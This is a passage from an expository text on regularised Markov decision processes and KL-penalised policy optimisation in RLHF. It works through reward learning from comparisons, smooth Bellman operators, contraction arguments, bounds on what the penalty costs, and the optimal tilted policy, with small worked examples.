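# Regularised Markov decision processes and policy optimisation against a learned reward

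## Markov decision processes, learned rewards and penalties on the policy

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of choice over time. At each step an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Reinforcement learning is the study of algorithms that find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with high total reward in an MDP. A regularised MDP subtracts a penalty from the reward, given by a convex function of the policy's action probabilities. When developers train a language model on human judgements, the penalty is usually for departing from a fixed reference policy, and the reward is an imperfect estimate.

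### States, actions and discounted reward

An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, a reward $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses the example of a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The transition probabilities describe how fast the room warms or cools, and the thermostat cannot change them.

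The value function is the total reward to expect from a given state onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

Suppose the room is either cold or comfortable. Heating makes a cold room comfortable in one step, a cold room without heating stays cold, and a comfortable room stays comfortable while the heater is on. Let $\gamma=0.9$. Starting from a cold room, a policy that always heats receives a reward of 0 in the first step and 1 in every later step, so the cold state has value $0.9+0.81+\dots=9$. If the policy instead heats a cold room with probability 1/2 at each step, the value drops to about 8.2, because the room stays cold for longer on average.

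The occupancy measure records where a policy spends its time, with the same discounting:

$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The entries of the occupancy measure sum to one. Starting from a cold room, the policy that always heats has occupancy 0.1 on "cold, heater on" and 0.9 on "comfortable, heater on". Expected discounted reward is the occupancy-weighted average of $r$ divided by $1-\gamma$, which again gives $0.9/0.1=9$. This total is linear in the occupancy measure, so an MDP can be written as a linear programme. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) treats the entropy-regularised problem as this linear programme with a conditional entropy term added.

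Linearity also gives an exact account of what a wrong reward does. If $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $r$ the true one, then a policy's apparent total exceeds its real total by

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,\big[\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)\big].$$

An error in a state that the policy never visits adds nothing to this sum. But training changes the policy, which changes the weights, and optimising for high $\hat r$ tends to move weight towards states where $\hat r$ is too high.

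### Learning a reward from comparisons

Unlike a thermostat's reward, the reward for a good summary or a helpful answer has no known formula, so researchers estimate it from human choices, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A labeller reads a prompt $x$ and two responses, and picks the better one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) released 64,832 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

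The standard model of these choices goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, and that the chance of one response winning depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points 95%. The likelihood of a candidate reward function is the product of these probabilities over all the observed choices. With $y_i^w$ for the winner and $y_i^l$ for the loser of comparison $i$, the learned reward maximises the logarithm of that product:

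$$\hat r=\arg\max_r\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^w)-r(x_i,y_i^l)\big).$$

In practice $r$ is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. If only that new layer is trained, fitting $r$ is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

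Preference probabilities depend only on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. Adding any function of the prompt to $r$ therefore leaves them unchanged, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states in a proposition, so the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries score zero on average. The labels are also noisy. In the same project, researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of a sample of comparisons.

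More labels reduce the noise, but only for comparisons the data cover. For rewards between 0 and 1 and choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) bounds the squared errors in reward differences, summed over the $n$ training pairs, by a quantity that does not grow with $n$. The average error on those pairs therefore falls as the dataset grows, but the bound covers no other pairs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that hidden scores exist. They prove that the expected loss is, up to constants, the mismatch between true and fitted preference probabilities, averaged over compared pairs. Each pair is weighted by how often it occurs, so rare pairs have little influence.

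*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives a small counterexample that shows how badly this can go. Four actions have true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1, and the reward model is linear in three features of the actions. Labellers compare the first action with the second $n-1$ times, and the second with the third just once. There is about a 27% chance that this single comparison favours the worse action. When it does, no other comparison corrects the error, and the maximum-likelihood fit ranks one of the two worst actions first at least half the time. The expected loss stays above 0.1 however large $n$ becomes, because the extra comparisons are all between the two worst actions and give no evidence that the other two are better.

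Pukdee and colleagues looked for the same effect in real preference data. They trained a linear reward layer on fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets in turn. They tested every version on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback, which contains general-purpose instructions. Training on UltraFeedback's own pairs gave 82% accuracy, compared with 78% for SHP and 74% and 75% for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, whose comparisons lean towards safety. The exact gaps should be treated with some caution, because another reward model supplied the test labels and the labellers behind the safety datasets may have judged by different standards. Still, the number of training pairs and the network were the same throughout.

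They explain this with a quantity they call connectivity, which measures how much two candidate reward functions that disagree about the test responses must also disagree about the pairs in the training data. If the two need hardly disagree about the training pairs, the data cannot separate them, and fitting may produce either. SHP had the highest connectivity to the test set and UltraFeedback had the largest gaps between scores, so connectivity alone does not determine which dataset is best.

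### Entropy, KL divergence and the regularised objective

The entropy of a distribution $p$ is $H(p)=-\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$. It is zero when one action has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln|A|$, when all actions are equally likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is the average of $\log(p(a)/q(a))$ over actions $a$ drawn from $p$. It is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are the same, and it is infinite if $p$ assigns positive probability to an action that has zero probability under $q$.

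Suppose that a prompt has two possible responses, that the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives each a probability of 0.5, and that the trained policy $\pi$ gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}=0.529-0.161=0.368.$$

The divergence is in nats because the logarithm is natural. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.511, so the order matters; in RLHF the trained policy comes first. The KL divergence from a policy to a uniform distribution always equals $\ln|A|$ minus the policy's entropy. Here the entropy of $\pi$ is 0.325, and $\ln 2-0.325$ is 0.368, the same divergence as before. An entropy bonus is therefore a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, apart from a constant.

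With these pieces the regularised objective is

$$J_\Omega(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\Big(r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,\Omega\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

The regularised value of a policy is the expected discounted reward minus $\beta$ times the discounted cost $\Omega$ of the policy's action probabilities in the states it visits. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, developed the general theory for any strongly convex $\Omega$, meaning one that curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. For a fixed policy, the regularised value is the ordinary value with $r-\beta\Omega$ as the reward. Finding the best policy is a different problem from the unregularised one, because the cost depends on the policy, and the Bellman equations for the optimum change as a result. RLHF replaces $r$ with the learned reward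 $\hat r$ and sets $\Omega(\pi(\cdot\mid s))=\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s))$.

Suppose the two responses above have learned rewards of 1 and 0. With $\beta=1$, the reference policy scores 0.5, the 0.9/0.1 policy scores $0.9-0.368=0.532$, and a policy that always gives the first response scores $1-\ln 2=0.307$. Shifting partway towards the first response therefore improves on the reference policy, but always giving that response scores worse than the reference. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 weakens the penalty, so the policy that always gives the first response scores highest, at 0.931, compared with 0.863 for the 0.9/0.1 policy.

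### Each token as an action, or the whole response

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, which makes it a policy in an MDP. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action as the next token, and the transition as appending that token to the state. The transitions are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy.

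The alternative is to treat the whole response $y$ as a single action. The state is then the prompt, the episode lasts one step, and there are no transitions to model. This is a contextual bandit problem, in which an agent sees a context, picks an action and receives a reward. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) analyses RLHF in this form, with a KL penalty.

A short calculation connects the two. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log ratio is a sum:

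$$\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{h}\ln\frac{\pi(y_h\mid x,y_{<h})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid x,y_{<h})}.$$

Averaging both sides over responses from $\pi$ shows that the KL divergence between whole responses equals the expected sum of the per-token KL divergences. If $\gamma=1$ and the token rewards add up to the reward for the response, every policy has the same objective value under both descriptions, so the same policy is optimal. Common implementations meet these conditions. They give the learned reward at the last token and zero at the others, and subtract the log-ratio penalty at every token, as Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) describe in *DPO Meets PPO*. Stiennon and colleagues likewise set $\gamma=1$.

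The agreement with the bandit description is easy to break. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward that arrives 200 tokens into a response is discounted to 13% of its value, which favours short answers in a way the bandit description does not. Penalties other than KL generally do not split into a sum over tokens. In a conversation or a task with software tools, the user or a tool writes part of the next state, so a single response is no longer the whole episode.

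Even when the objectives agree, the learning problem can differ. Zhong and colleagues prove that finding the best response of length $H$ from a vocabulary of $A$ tokens can take $A^H$ trials when each response gets one score, and far fewer when every token gets a score. Most of this reduction comes from the extra information in the token scores, which human comparisons of whole responses do not directly provide.

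### Reasons for a penalty

Papers give several reasons for regularising, often in the same sentence, and the reasons call for different penalties. One is exploration. An entropy bonus keeps the policy from settling on a single action before it has tried the others, and the bonus can fade away once the agent has learned enough. Another is stability. Trust Region Policy Optimization (2015) limits the KL divergence between each policy and the one before it, because large updates based on noisy estimates can ruin a policy. Enough small updates can still take the policy arbitrarily far from where it started. A third reason is mathematical. An ordinary MDP may have many optimal policies, but Geist and colleagues prove that a strongly convex regulariser leaves exactly one. Any positive $\beta$ is enough for this purpose.

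All three reasons for regularising would apply even if the reward were perfect. For policies that learn from human comparisons, though, the main concern is that the learned reward may be wrong. Addressing it requires a fixed reference policy and a $\beta$ large enough to keep the policy close to it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, included a KL penalty partly to stop the policy "moving too far from the range where r is valid". Their labellers had compared samples from the original model, so if the policy wrote very different text, its scores would not be based on human choices about such text.

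They also tried the other obvious remedy, collecting fresh comparisons from the policy as it changes. On summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh data 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on comparisons of the original model's samples. On two simpler tasks, continuing a text in a cheerful or a descriptive style, fresh data made no real difference. Both kinds of run used the penalty, so on summarisation the penalty alone did not make up for stale data.

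A KL penalty measures the policy's distance from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, not where $\hat r$ is wrong. It protects against reward errors only to the extent that those errors are smaller on text that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is likely to generate. This is reasonable to expect when $\hat r$ is trained on comparisons between samples from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but it needs to be checked when the samples come from other models or human authors.

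## How a penalty changes the Bellman equations

In an ordinary MDP, the values of states under the best policy satisfy a consistency condition. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards is worth

$$q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

and the value of the state is the largest of these action values, $v(s)=\max_a q(s,a)$. This is the Bellman optimality equation. As an example, take an agent that faces one decision over and over. It can stay, which pays 1 and brings the same decision round again, or leave, which pays 0 and ends the problem. With $\gamma=0.9$ the equation is $v=\max(1+0.9v,\,0)$. Its solution is $v=10$, and the best policy always stays.

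A penalty on the policy changes only the maximum in the Bellman optimality equation. Geist and colleagues build their theory of regularised MDPs on this change, and most of the standard results still hold.

### The regularised operators

A Bellman operator takes a guess at the value function and returns a new one by looking one step ahead. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the regularised evaluation operator averages the action values and subtracts the penalty:

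$$[T_{\pi,\Omega}v](s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,q(s,a)-\beta\,\Omega\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The regularised optimality operator does the same with the best distribution $p$ over actions in each state:

$$[T_{*,\Omega}v](s)=\max_{p}\Big\{\sum_a p(a)\,q(s,a)-\beta\,\Omega(p)\Big\}.$$

With the penalty, the best $p$ is usually a mixture of actions. Without it, searching over distributions would do no better than searching over single actions, because an average of action values cannot exceed the largest of them.

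Geist and colleagues use the same $\Omega$ in every state. A KL penalty does not quite fit this, since the reference probabilities $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)$ differ from state to state. The proofs still hold unchanged because they treat each state separately. Roger, Qian and colleagues (2026) define a separate regulariser for each state in *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning*.

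### From a hard maximum to a smooth one

The maximisation in the optimality operator has a name in convex analysis. It is the Legendre–Fenchel transform, or convex conjugate, of the penalty:

$$\Omega_\beta^*(q)=\max_{p}\Big\{\sum_a p(a)\,q(a)-\beta\,\Omega(p)\Big\}.$$

The regularised Bellman equation is then $v(s)=\Omega^*_\beta(q(s,\cdot))$, with $\Omega^*_\beta$ in the place of the ordinary maximum.

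The ordinary maximum of two numbers has a kink where they are equal. At that point a tiny change in either number moves the best policy all the way from one action to the other. A strongly convex $\Omega$ removes the kink. Suppose two different distributions both reached the maximum. The distribution halfway between them would have the average of their rewards, but a cost strictly below the average of their costs, so it would score higher than either. That is a contradiction, so only one distribution $p^*$ reaches the maximum. If $q(a)$ rises by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the maximum rises by about $p^*(a)\,\varepsilon$. The gradient of the smooth maximum is therefore the optimal policy:

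$$\nabla\Omega^*_\beta(q)=p^*.$$

This argument needs only strict convexity, meaning that the graph of $\Omega$ has no straight segments. Roger and colleagues remark that strict convexity is enough for their main results too. Strong convexity also limits how fast $p^*$ can change with $q$, to a rate proportional to $1/\beta$. Because the new equation is differentiable, methods from calculus can be applied to it, and *Bridging the Gap between Newton-Raphson Method and Regularized Policy Iteration* (2023) links it to Newton's method for solving equations.

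Geist and colleagues took the smooth maximum from Mensch and Blondel, who had used it in *Differentiable Dynamic Programming for Structured Prediction and Attention* (2018). Three of its properties matter below. Raising any action value never lowers it. Adding a constant $c$ to every action value adds $c$ to it. And it stays close to the ordinary maximum: if the penalty $\beta\Omega$ always lies between $L$ and $U$, then

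$$\max_a q(a)-U\;\le\;\Omega^*_\beta(q)\;\le\;\max_a q(a)-L.$$

The left side holds because the policy can always put all its probability on the best action and incur a penalty of at most $U$. The right side holds because the average action value under any policy is at most the largest action value, and the penalty is at least $L$ for every policy.

### Shannon entropy, KL divergence and Tsallis entropy

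For an entropy bonus, $\Omega(p)=\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another must gain nothing, so $q(a)-\beta\ln p(a)$ has to be the same for every action. Hence $p(a)$ is proportional to $e^{q(a)/\beta}$, which is the softmax distribution. Substituting this back gives

$$\Omega^*_\beta(q)=\beta\ln\sum_a e^{q(a)/\beta}.$$

For a KL penalty, the same steps give

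$$\Omega^*_\beta(q)=\beta\ln\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{q(a)/\beta},$$

and a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{q(a)/\beta}$, the form that the next section takes up. This smooth maximum lies between the average of $q$ under the reference policy, which it approaches as $\beta$ grows, and the ordinary maximum, which it approaches as $\beta$ shrinks to zero (provided the reference gives the best action some probability).

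Both penalties leave some probability on every action that the reference allows, however bad the action is. The slope of $p\ln p$ is infinite at $p=0$, so the first sliver of probability on an action always earns more in lower cost than it loses in reward. Lee, Choi and Oh (2017), in *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization*, avoid this with a form of Tsallis entropy, $\Omega(p)=\tfrac12\big(\sum_a p(a)^2-1\big)$. Its slope at zero is finite, and the optimal policy is

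$$p^*(a)=\max\big(q(a)/\beta-\tau,\;0\big),$$

where the threshold $\tau$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Actions with $q(a)/\beta$ below the threshold get exactly zero. When there are only two actions, the worse one drops out as soon as it trails by $\beta$ or more.

The table compares the regularisers for three actions with values 1, 0.6 and 0, and $\beta=1$.

| Regulariser | Smooth maximum | Optimal probabilities |
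|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Shannon entropy | 1.71 | 0.491, 0.329, 0.180 |
| KL to the reference (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.46 | 0.342, 0.344, 0.314 |
| Tsallis entropy | 1.09 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 |

With Tsallis entropy, the second action gets zero probability when $\beta$ is 0.4 or less, and the third gets some probability only when $\beta$ is above 1.6. The KL policy is nearly even here because the reference policy gives the most probability to the action with the lowest reward, which offsets the differences in reward.

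Most other regularisers have no such formula. A computer can still evaluate the smooth maximum efficiently, because the problem reduces to solving one equation in one unknown, whatever the number of actions (*The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, 2024).

The Shannon formula can also be interpreted in terms of noise. Mai and Jaillet (2020), in *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks*, prove that an entropy-regularised MDP is equivalent to one with random rewards, a model that economists have used since the 1980s to describe people's choices. Each action's reward includes independent noise drawn from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), and the agent sees the noise before it acts. The softmax gives the probability that each action turns out best, and the smooth maximum is the expected value of the best one, up to a constant. This noise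 differs from errors in a learned reward because the agent really receives the noisy reward, whereas a policy that exploits an error in $\hat r$ gains nothing in $r$.

### Contraction and the unique optimal policy

Defining a regularised value function as the solution of $v=T_{*,\Omega}v$ requires that equation to have exactly one solution. Geist and colleagues show that it does by proving that the operator is a contraction, which means that applying it to any two functions $v_1$ and $v_2$ shrinks the largest difference between them in any state, $\|v_1-v_2\|_\infty$, to at most $\gamma$ times what it was.

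Take two guesses $v_1$ and $v_2$ and a state where the operator gives $v_1$ the higher result. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy that reaches the maximum for $v_1$. It is also available for $v_2$, though perhaps not the best choice there, so

$$[T_{*,\Omega}v_1](s)-[T_{*,\Omega}v_2](s)\;\le\;[T_{\pi_1,\Omega}v_1](s)-[T_{\pi_1,\Omega}v_2](s).$$

The reward and the penalty, $\beta\Omega(\pi_1(\cdot\mid s))$, are the same in both terms on the right, so they cancel. This leaves $\gamma$ times an average of $v_1-v_2$ over next states, which is at most $\gamma\|v_1-v_2\|_\infty$. At states where $v_2$ gives the higher result, the same argument works with the roles swapped.

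A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application reaches it from any start. In the stay-or-leave problem with $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference, the regularised equation is

$$v=\ln\frac{e^{1+0.9v}+1}{2}.$$

Applying the operator repeatedly to 0 gives 0.62, 1.06 and 1.39, and the values converge to about 3.26. Their distance from that limit falls from 3.26 to 2.64, 2.21 and 1.87, each less than 0.9 times the one before.

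The penalty cancels whatever the size of $\beta$, and whether or not the regulariser is convex, because for a fixed policy the penalty is just a number in each state. *Fast Regularized Policy Mirror Descent with One-Step TD Updates* (2026) assumes only that the regulariser is convex when it characterises regularised values as unique fixed points. The argument also extends to agents that do not know the transition probabilities. The operator in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) takes the worst case over a set of possible transitions, with a KL-type smooth maximum inside, and is still a contraction with factor $\gamma$.

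The discount factor, however, is essential. If the objective is the average reward per step, there is no $\gamma$ to shrink the differences, so Roger and colleagues get the shrinkage from the reference policy instead. They assume that an agent following it forgets where it started after some number of steps, and ask how much of this property the regularised policy keeps. Under a KL penalty, the regularised policy gives each action at least $e^{-R/\beta}$ times its reference probability, where $R$ is the largest gap between action values in any state. When forgetting takes more than one step, a larger $\beta$ therefore improves the guaranteed convergence rate, but it also moves the solution further from that of the original problem. With discounting, the guaranteed rate is $\gamma$ for every $\beta$.

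Strong convexity of the penalty makes the optimal policy unique. Let $v_{*,\Omega}$ be the fixed point of $T_{*,\Omega}$, and let $\pi_{*,\Omega}$ be the policy that reaches the maximum in every state when $v_{*,\Omega}$ is the guess. Evaluating that policy gives back $v_{*,\Omega}$, so this is its regularised value. For any policy $\pi$, applying $T_{*,\Omega}$ to a guess gives at least as much as applying $T_{\pi,\Omega}$. Larger guesses never lead to smaller results, so the same is true after any number of applications, and in the limit $v_{*,\Omega}$ is at least the regularised value of $\pi$. If the two values are equal in every state, then $\pi$ must also reach the maximum in every state. By strong convexity, only one distribution does so in each state, so $\pi$ equals $\pi_{*,\Omega}$.

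If two routes to a goal are equally good in an ordinary MDP, every mixture of them is optimal. Lee and colleagues give this as a reason to regularise, because a car that has learned only one of the routes has to plan again when an accident blocks that route. A strongly convex penalty makes only one mixture optimal, and when the penalty is entropy or Tsallis entropy, two actions of equal value get equal probability.

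### The linear-programming route

Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, had already reached a smooth Bellman equation by a different route. They maximise average reward, which is linear in the long-run frequencies of state–action pairs, and subtract a convex function of those frequencies. A constrained problem of this kind has a dual, a second problem with one variable for each constraint. When the convex function is the KL divergence between the policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states the agent visits, the dual variables satisfy

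$$v(s)=\beta\ln\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\beta\Big[r(s,a)-\rho+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is the best regularised average reward. This is the KL smooth maximum again, with $\rho$ subtracted at every step in place of discounting.

Geist and colleagues penalise the action probabilities in each state, while Neu and colleagues penalise the joint distribution of states and actions. The two theories agree for the averaged KL divergence above. Neu and colleagues also study the KL divergence between the joint distributions themselves, which penalises visiting unusual states as well as taking unusual actions. No penalty on action probabilities alone can reproduce this effect.

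One advantage of working with state–action frequencies is that the total KL penalty is convex in them, as Neu and colleagues proved. The penalty is not in general convex in the policy, because the policy also determines how often each state occurs, as Müller and Cayci point out in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*.

### What the penalty costs in the original problem

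The regularised optimum solves a changed problem, so it usually earns less ordinary reward than the true optimum. Geist and colleagues bound the loss. Write $v_*$ for the best ordinary value, and let the penalty $\beta\Omega$ lie between $L$ and $U$ as before. The policy that achieves $v_*$ pays at most $U$ per step, and at most $U/(1-\gamma)$ in total after discounting, so its regularised value is at least $v_*-U/(1-\gamma)$. The regularised optimum has a regularised value at least that high. Its own penalty is at least $L/(1-\gamma)$ in total, and its ordinary value is higher than its regularised value by exactly the penalty it pays. Therefore

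$$v_*-\frac{U-L}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;v^{\pi_{*,\Omega}}\;\le\;v_*.$$

For KL divergence to a uniform reference over two actions, $L=0$ and $U=\beta\ln 2$. In the stay-or-leave problem with $\beta=1$, the bound guarantees that the regularised optimum has an ordinary value of at least $10-6.93=3.07$. The regularised optimum stays with probability 0.981 and has an ordinary value of 8.37. The bound is loose mostly because it ignores the regularised optimum's total penalty of 5.10, which is the gap between its ordinary value and its regularised value of 3.26.

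| $\beta$ | Regularised value | Probability of staying | Ordinary value | Guaranteed ordinary value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.51 | 0.765 | 2.45 | −3.86 |
| 1 | 3.26 | 0.981 | 8.37 | 3.07 |
| 0.5 | 6.53 | 0.999999 | 9.9999 | 6.53 |
| 0.1 | 9.31 | 1.000000 | 10.0000 | 9.31 |

The guaranteed bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to $\beta$, but the actual loss falls almost to zero between $\beta=1$ and $\beta=0.5$. At $\beta=2$ the guarantee excludes no policy, because no policy in this problem can have a negative value.

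The example also shows that an entropy bonus and a KL penalty to a uniform reference can lead to different policies. The two differ by a constant, $\beta\ln 2$ per step, which makes no difference if every policy runs for the same number of steps, but here the policy decides when the problem ends. If the agent receives an entropy bonus with $\beta=1$ until it leaves, it stays with probability 0.99995 and its ordinary value is 9.995, compared with 8.37 under the KL penalty. The value is lower under the KL penalty because each further step of near-certain staying is penalised, and the agent can stop the penalties by leaving. The same distinction applies to a language model, which also decides when its response ends.

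Tsallis entropy does better still in this problem. Staying is worth 10 more than leaving, far more than $\beta=1$, so the regularised optimum never leaves and loses nothing. Lee and colleagues prove that the loss under Tsallis entropy is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{|A|-1}{2|A|},$$

compared with $\beta\ln|A|/(1-\gamma)$ under Shannon entropy. With 1,000 actions, the factors multiplying $\beta/(1-\gamma)$ are about 0.5 and 6.9. They checked the pattern on a simulated unicycle that steers towards one point and away from another, dividing its controls into more and more actions. The loss under Shannon entropy kept growing with the logarithm of the number of actions, while the loss under Tsallis entropy levelled off.

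Comparing Shannon and Tsallis entropy at the same $\beta$ somewhat favours Tsallis entropy, because its penalty has a smaller range (0.25 for two actions, against 0.69 for Shannon entropy). The theorems also rank only the bounds, and the losses need not follow the same order in every problem. But the loss under Shannon entropy does grow with the number of actions, because a softmax leaves small probabilities on many bad actions.

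Neu and colleagues tested a fixed penalty in a small grid world with rewards of 5, 50 and 200, where the largest reward was furthest from the start. The agent had to learn the transition probabilities as it went. Value iteration with a uniform reference and a constant $\beta$ never found the best policy at any $\beta$ they tried. Methods that updated the reference or lowered $\beta$ during training sometimes did. Neu and colleagues concluded that keeping both the reference and $\beta$ fixed is a bad choice, which is sound advice when the reward is correct and the aim is to maximise it.

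### Much smaller losses when the penalty is weak

The collapse of the loss in the table is typical of finite problems. Müller and Cayci show that, for a KL penalty with a reference that gives every action some probability, the loss shrinks exponentially in $1/\beta$. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest amount by which any suboptimal action falls short of the best action in its state, measured in $q$ under the optimal policy. For $\beta\le 1$ their bound has the form

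$$v_*-v^{\pi_{*,\Omega}}\;\le\;C\,\Big(\frac1\beta\Big)^{c}e^{-\Delta/\beta},$$

where $C$ and $c$ depend on the problem but not on $\beta$. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so no better exponential rate is possible.

The proof follows the regularised optimum as the penalty weakens and $t=1/\beta$ grows. The logarithm of each action's probability changes with $t$ at a rate equal to the action's advantage, which is how much better it is to take that action once than to follow the current policy. Once the policy is nearly optimal, every suboptimal action has an advantage of about $-\Delta$ or lower, so its probability falls at least about as fast as $e^{-\Delta t}$. In the stay-or-leave problem $\Delta=10$, and for small $\beta$ the probability of leaving is very close to $512\,e^{-10/\beta}$, which has the predicted exponent.

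The constants in Müller and Cayci's bound can be large. At $\beta=1$, the bound on the loss in this problem is 200, though the largest possible loss is 10. At $\beta=0.5$, it falls to 1.11, which is below the general bound of 3.47 but far above the actual loss of about 0.0001. The same analysis shows that when several policies are optimal, the regularised optimum approaches the one with the smallest total KL divergence from the reference as $\beta$ goes to zero.

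Neither bound is of much use for a language model. If we treat the whole response as one action, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ disappears. For KL divergence to a reference, $U$ is then $\beta$ times the logarithm of one over the smallest reference probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 200 tokens, the least likely response has a probability of at most $50{,}000^{-200}$, so $U$ is at least $2{,}164\,\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$ the guarantee allows a loss of 216 points of reward, although a lead of three points is enough to win 95% of comparisons. The exponential bound fails because, among so many responses, some will score almost exactly as well as the best, so $\Delta$ is close to zero and the fast decay begins only at a tiny $\beta$.

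Müller and Cayci note that the loss is also at most $\beta$ times the total KL divergence of an optimal policy from the reference, because the regularised optimum must score at least as well as that policy on the regularised objective. This bound is simpler and more informative. If the reference in the stay-or-leave problem already stays 90% of the time, it limits the loss to $1.05\,\beta$, whereas the worst-case bound gives $23\,\beta$. The same argument applies to any other policy, so a policy whose KL divergence from the reference is 10 nats can beat the regularised optimum by at most $10\,\beta$, however many responses there are. When training uses a learned reward, this limits the policy's advantage in $\hat r$, not in $r$.

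## The optimal policy under a KL penalty to a reference policy

When a whole response counts as a single action, the KL-regularised problem has an exact solution. For a prompt $x$, the policy with the highest expected learned reward, after subtracting $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference, is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

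The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the learned reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the results sum to one. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. One extra point of learned reward multiplies a response's odds against any other response by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, starts by solving the formula for $\hat r$ instead of $\pi^*$.

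### The formula and the cost of missing the optimum

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula with a Lagrange multiplier, which amounts to the argument already used for the softmax. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a proof that also measures how much worse every other policy is. Leaving out the prompt, the formula for $\pi^*$ implies

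$$\hat r(y)=\beta\ln Z+\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Substituting this into the regularised objective cancels the reference policy:

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,\hat r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

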